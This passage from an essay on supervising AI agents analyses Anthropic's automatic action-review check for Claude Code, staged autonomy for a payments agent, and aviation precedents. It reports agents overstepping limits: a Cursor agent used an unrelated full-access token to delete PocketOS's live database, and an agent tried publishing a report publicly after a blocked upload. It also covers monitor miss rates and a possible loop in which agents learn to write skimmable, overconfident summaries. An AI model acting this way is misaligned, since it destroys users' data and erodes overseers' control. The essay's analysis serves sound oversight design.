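| **Serious harm** | Review in batches, with a tested way back: settings on the live website | A person approves first: database deletions, rules that could expose customer data |

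Anthropic sorts the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a similar way when automatic review is on. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to automatic review.

The agent shouldn't decide which category an action belongs in. Anthropic's list of reasons agents take dangerous actions includes mistaking a shared resource for one used only for testing. An agent that made this mistake would label a dangerous deletion as harmless. The company can avoid this by classifying the servers in advance and enforcing the limits outside the agent.

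Operators can also approve a plan instead of each step, and Claude Code's users seem to examine plans more closely. But the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A company could have software compare each action with the approved plan, then show the operator all the resulting changes together at the end. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend this kind of batch review because it lets the operator judge related actions side by side. Batch review comes too late for irreversible steps, so the plan should list each of those separately.

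### A second system that reviews routine actions

Anthropic's automatic check is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful for a second stage to reason about. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the check stopped the agent from publishing the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

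In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. However, Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

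In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. An approved plan that names each irreversible step could help, because the check would no longer have to infer what the user meant.

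#### Does it prevent more harm than manual approval?

Anthropic graded flagged sessions from May and June 2026 for harm, including some with automatic review, which was still optional then. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 percent of the flagged sessions with automatic review, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. The gap persisted at every severity level the company tested.

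Users chose their own mode, which could explain much of the gap. In March, Anthropic had told users that automatic review was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Those who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval, so serious harm would be more common there even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

The comparison also counts only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, and 63 in each group caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though automatic review had prevented no additional harm. The safety systems might well flag more automatic sessions, because the agent works longer without a person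 and may set off more alarms. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm, so a comparison per action could favour automatic review even more.

Finally, a model graded the sessions. If it misses the same kinds of harm as the check, it would overlook some of what the check let through. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the model graded, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap could be due to chance. A stronger test would switch a random half of users to automatic review a month before the rest, then have people grade a random sample of all sessions.

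The planted-command experiment is better evidence because the testers and the automatic check reviewed the same commands. The check caught far more. Together, the two results make it likely that automatic review works better than approving commands out of habit, but they don't show that it works better than reading them carefully. Anthropic wrote in March that for people who carefully approve every action, the switch to automatic review was "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

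#### Does the overtrust move to the reviewer?

An engineer who turns on automatic review has to decide how far to trust the check, and its record could mislead her too. Suppose the agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the March rates, the check blocks 8 of the dangerous actions, misses the other 2, and also blocks about 40 harmless ones. The engineer can see the roughly 48 blocks, most of them mistaken, but probably not the 2 misses. She may conclude that the check is too strict and loosen it, even though the dangerous actions it missed are the ones that could hurt her.

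But a company can test a check much more easily than it can test a person. It can run a thousand known errors through the check overnight without tiring or annoying anyone. If the check catches 300 out of 300, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1 percent for errors of that kind. Unlike the testers, the check in the planted-command experiment also did as well late in a session as early on.

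The agent and the check may still fail together. In March, both were models from the same developer, so they might misread a vague instruction in the same way. An update could also change both at once. The company should therefore rerun its tests after each update and include mistakes that people or other developers' models have found.

People may also give the agent riskier work once a check is in place. Anthropic's testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did, so a company that replaced similar reviewers with the check would lose the whole benefit if its agents then attempted eight times as many dangerous actions. If its reviewers had already been as good as the check, any increase in dangerous actions would increase harm.

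After the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. A user who has approved nothing for weeks then has to judge an unusual case, the situation that worried Bainbridge. But in the example, about one in six blocked actions is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions, so the user has a much better reason to read the blocked ones.

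### Which proposals have been tested?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists most of these measures, and several others, for developers and employers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires, and that training the agents could make this worse. Developers often train language models on people's feedback. If they count approvals as successes, and tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Operators would then look even less closely. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not measure it in a deployed agent.

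It sorts the measures into six groups:

| Group | Examples | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Recording one's own view first, questions about assumptions | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Choice of decisions | Limits on what the agent may do alone, batch review, automatic checks | Automatic checks tested with agents, the rest hardly at all |
| Monitoring | Review times, refusal rates, planted errors, audits | Planted errors measure screeners' performance well |
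| Training | Working without AI, learning to spot errors and one's own fatigue | Manual work and practice with failures helped in short simulations |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Field data from screeners, who did worse over time mainly under a heavy load |
| Roles | Expert reviewers who don't benefit from approval, no output targets | Mostly argument |

Two of the monitoring ideas are new in the paper and untested. One is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue, which could reveal the feedback loop.

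Some of the evidence for the paper's main claim is weaker than the wording suggests. For example, the paper cites the Polish colonoscopy study for declining skill and vigilance, but the later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, the paper argues that users judge the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

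Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend combining several measures, but nobody seems to have tested a combination. Their best argument is that breaks, rotation, planted errors, audits and separate roles don't depend on the operator's judgement at the time. An operator who is too tired to read a firewall rule may also be too tired to notice that she has stopped reading, but a scheduled break happens anyway. The measures can also undermine each other. If the engineer's manager plants errors to make her read more carefully and also sets a target for the number of changes she approves, she will probably put the target first.

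## When should an agent be given more authority, and when less?

An engineer's trust in an agent can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Her company, however, decides how much authority the agent has, meaning which actions it may take without asking, and is responsible for that decision. Trust and authority can differ for good reasons. For example, she may be right to trust the agent with database migrations while the company still requires approval, because a bad migration would put the company out of business.

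In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent to only observing it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases the choice on how much accountability an organisation will accept for what its agent does. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay within the lowest three of its own five levels. At the third level, agents act, but people can still interrupt them and reverse their actions.

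Other proposals set conditions for moving between levels. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent holds authority separately for each skill. To be promoted, it needs evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation. It is demoted automatically when quality drops. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that expired evidence can't support a promotion, and that good analysis doesn't show that an agent can safely act on it. Nobody seems to have run such a scheme for months and published the results.

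### Four stages for a payments agent

Suppose the engineer's company starts a 26-week programme in which an agent makes 200 configuration changes a week to a payments service. The company can undo about 150 of these within a minute, such as a change to how long the service waits for a bank to reply. The other 50 or so are hard to undo, such as deleting old transaction records or changing which account pays out refunds.

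| Stage | What opens it | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests changes, which engineers make | A written definition of failure | |
| 2. Acts after approval | 400 suggestions without a failure, and a test of what the agent's credentials allow | A new model version that does worse on past tasks |
| 3. Acts alone on reversible changes | 3,000 clean changes in stage 2, a tested undo, reviewers who catch 48 of 60 planted errors, and a takeover drill | A failure, an undo that doesn't work, a failed drill, or an untested model version |
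| 4. Acts alone on most changes | 3,000 clean changes of the kind that is hard to undo | Any of the same events |

The company defines a failure as a change that would interrupt payments or send money to the wrong place. Such a change still counts if a reviewer stops it, because in stage 3 nobody would stop it.

One event is enough to demote an agent, but promotion takes months. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* accepts this asymmetry and suggests a waiting period after each promotion or demotion, so that an agent doesn't keep switching between levels. The company can also make a demotion less disruptive by applying it only to the kind of change that failed.

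Failures will be too rare to give much warning. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends tracking near misses, which are usually much more common than losses. In a near miss, this agent might start a change on the wrong server and then correct itself. If near misses rise from two a week to eight, the company can investigate before any payment fails.

Even in stage 4, a short list of actions, such as deleting customer records, should require a person's approval each time. Anthropic builds a similar list into Claude Code, which doesn't automatically approve certain deletions in any mode unless the user turns that protection off.

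### Counting to 3,000

The agent spends two weeks in stage 1, but those 400 changes don't count toward stage 3 because the engineers carried them out themselves. By the rule of three, 3,000 changes without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. At 200 changes a week this takes 15 weeks, so the agent qualifies for stage 3 at the end of week 17.

A single failure delays this. The upper bound after one failure in n changes is about 4.74/n, so the company would need 4,740 changes, or almost 24 weeks.

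Suppose the vendor replaces the agent's model at the end of week 12, when the agent has made 2,000 clean changes in stage 2. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, shows that an old version's record counts in full only if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) with 90 percent confidence instead of certainty, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios from the old conditions could replace only about 120 from the new ones. At that rate, the agent's 2,000 old changes could replace about 240 changes made with the new model.

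| What happens | When the agent qualifies for stage 3 |
|---|---|
| No failure and no update | Week 17 |
| One failure, no update | Week 26 |
| Update in week 12, old record counts in full | Week 17 |
| Update in week 12, old record counts for 12 percent | Week 26 |
| Update in week 12, old record counts for nothing | Week 27 |

The 12 percent is specific to that example, and the benefit of adding more old evidence levelled off, so 240 may be too high. But the table shows how much depends on a judgement the company can't get from its logs.

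If the vendor replaced the model every 12 weeks, a strict restart would keep the agent in stage 2 forever, because the count would never pass 2,400. The company could stay on one model version for longer if the vendor offers that. It can also test a new version before giving it any work by running it overnight through the 2,000 earlier requests on a copy of the service. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, uses replays like this to demote an agent automatically when an upgrade worsens its results.

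A replay is better for exposing a bad model than for proving a good one safe, because it runs on a copy with no real customers or banks. A sensible rule would send the agent back to stage 1 if the new version fails the replay. If it passes, the agent could keep its current stage but restart the count towards the next one.

The company can't reach stage 4 in 26 weeks, because 3,000 hard-to-undo changes would take 60 weeks at 50 a week. It could get there sooner by making more changes reversible, for example by holding every deletion for two days before it takes effect.

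### Testing the people too

How much the clean record shows about the agent depends on how well the reviewers catch errors. If the company plants errors at about the rate airports do, its reviewers will see six a week, or 60 in ten weeks. If they catch 48, their catch rate is 80 percent, give or take 10 points.

If reviewers catch 80 percent of real failures and the rest go unnoticed, the company needs 3,750 clean changes instead of 3,000, which would take almost 19 weeks. If reviewers catch 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, it needs about 22,000, which would take more than two years. Comparing each day's payments with the banks' records would reveal some of the failures that reviewers miss.

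In week 14, the company runs a drill on a copy of the service. It switches the agent off, introduces a fault that the engineers haven't seen, and measures how long they take to restore payments. If the engineers need 50 minutes and the business can tolerate only a 30-minute outage, the agent stays in stage 2 until they get faster or the company builds a quicker way to restore the last working settings. The company should repeat the drill every few months, because the engineers will get less practice once the agent works alone.

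### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation regulators have widened airlines' authority in steps for decades. A twin-engine airliner has to be able to reach an airport on one engine, and from 1953 American rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the agency raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for airlines that met its conditions.

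The original conditions were based on performance in service. Each combination of aircraft and engine needed 250,000 hours across the world's fleet. An airline needed 12 consecutive months of experience with that combination before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at 120 minutes before it could fly 180.

The design rules in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* also limit in-flight engine shutdowns to 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes, and 0.01 beyond that. At a rate of 0.02, there would be five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. The manufacturer must list every shutdown with its cause and, unless the rate is already low enough, show that a fix works.

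An airline can also lose some of this authority. It must report a shutdown within 96 hours. If its 12-month rate goes over the limit, it must investigate and submit its findings within 30 days. The FAA doesn't withdraw approval just because the rate is high, since one shutdown can push a small fleet over the limit. It may reduce the permitted distance if the airline's maintenance or operating practices are to blame. The payments company can be stricter because returning to stage 2 only adds some reviewing time, whereas an airline might have to give up a route.

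An aircraft engine's record is stronger evidence of reliability than an agent's. Pilots notice when an engine stops, but a wrong payment setting can go unnoticed for months. Airlines around the world fly the same engine in an approved configuration, while a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight. A regulator also reviews the evidence for an engine, whereas the payments company judges its own project.

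A twin-engine plane can also rely on its second engine if the first fails. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the second engine also fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000, if the two failures are independent. Failures of an agent and the model that checks its work are less likely to be independent.

Agent vendors could pool data in the same way. If 50 companies used the same version for similar work and each made 200 changes a week, they would together reach 3,000 in about two days, instead of each taking months after an update. The companies would have to report failures as airlines do, and someone would have to decide whose work is similar enough to count.

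The FAA also accepts tests in place of service experience, and it reports that airlines have gained most later approvals through this faster route. The tests for a new aircraft include the longest permitted diversion on one engine and flights with the worst system failures that could occur in service. A company that wants to give an agent more authority early can cite this precedent only if its own tests are equally demanding.

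Regulators can also approve an aircraft type before they have evidence for its whole lifetime. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a type might make only a thousand test flights, while a successful one may make a hundred million flights. The test flights can provide enough evidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and those six months provide evidence for the next six. The payments company could likewise approve each stage only until its next review.

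### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume and looked for an access token that would allow the deletion.

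The agent found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it gave access to everything in the account. Nine seconds later, the agent had deleted the database and the backups stored on the same volume. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

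The hosting provider, Railway, later recovered all the data, Abdelwahab reported for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The PocketOS team may have had good reason to trust the agent with test environments. But someone saved that token where the agent could read it, which let the agent delete live data. Nobody had decided to give it this authority, and it had no record of doing such work safely. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, but they didn't limit what the token could do.

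Whether the deletion could be undone depended on whether it was made through Railway's dashboard or its API. The dashboard held deletions for 48 hours, but the API, which the agent used, carried them out immediately. (Railway has since added the delay to the API.) A company that had tested the undo only in the dashboard would have wrongly classified the agent's deletion as reversible.

Crane says every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available but the site didn't make that clear. On either account, the payments company should find out what its agent's credentials allow before stage 2 begins, for instance by trying to delete a dummy database with each one. Crane also published the agent's explanation of which rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked.

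Amazon Web Services gave a similar explanation for an outage in December 2025 that involved its coding agent, Kiro. It told The Stack that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That distinction doesn't much help a company decide how much authority to give an agent, because the agent can do whatever its permissions allow. After the outage, Amazon Web Services required peer review for access to live systems.

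It is less clear whether Amazon's retail business also gave AI less authority. The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026).

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, which already implies something like staged oversight. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

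These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the National Law Review. Those uses include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Rules for AI built into regulated products follow in 2028.

The payments agent probably falls outside them. In critical infrastructure, Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components. According to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this excludes systems meant only for automation or service efficiency.

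Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In the life-support experiment described earlier, most of the students who had only been warned about failures still missed the first one. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch, so an inspector would learn more from a company's tests of whether its overseers catch planted errors than from its training materials.

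### The case for moving faster

Waiting 15 weeks for 3,000 changes may be far too cautious for changes that are easy to undo. If a bad change costs $500 before someone reverses it, and a $5 check catches 80 percent of failures, checking saves money only when more than 1.25 percent of changes are bad. The company can rule that out with 240 clean reversible changes, which would take less than two weeks. It could then open stage 3 after week 4 instead of week 17 and save almost $10,000 in reviews.

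The same calculation supports more caution with changes that are hard to undo. If a failed change costs $20,000, checking each one saves money unless the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. Showing that the rate is that low would take 9,600 changes without a failure, or almost four years at 50 a week. A single threshold of 0.1 percent is therefore too strict for changes that are easy to undo and too lax for those that are hard to undo.

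Waiting for a person's approval costs the most during an outage. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first when software breaks and call a person only when they can't fix the problem. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute and an engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and approve a repair, waiting for approval costs $15,000. Tane has founded a company on this premise, so he stands to gain if people accept it.

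Human approval may also add very little where an automatic check already runs, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

### The case against

The $500 figure holds only if someone notices the bad change quickly. A setting that makes one payment in 500 fail could go unnoticed for months, and by then the loss would no longer be small, even though the change takes a minute to reverse. The company should stop requiring approval early only for changes whose failures would set off an alarm.

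Evidence of reliability also costs more to collect once changes no longer need approval. In stage 2, the company is already paying reviewers to look at all 200 changes a week. If it later audits only 20 a week, auditing 3,000 changes will take almost three years. A company that moves quickly through stage 2 may never learn how reliable its agent is, and the next model update will make the little it knows less relevant.

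Hochstein compares putting agents in charge of outages to automating a control system with what may be the most complex software ever built, and expects strange failures. Under Tane's plan, engineers would also no longer run the systems day to day and would be called in only for problems the agent couldn't solve, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

Anthropic's result supports changing who checks an agent's work, but it doesn't show that an agent is reliable enough to do more. If the payments company's reviewers catch only 14 percent of planted errors, the company can add an automatic check before their review and leave the agent's permissions unchanged.
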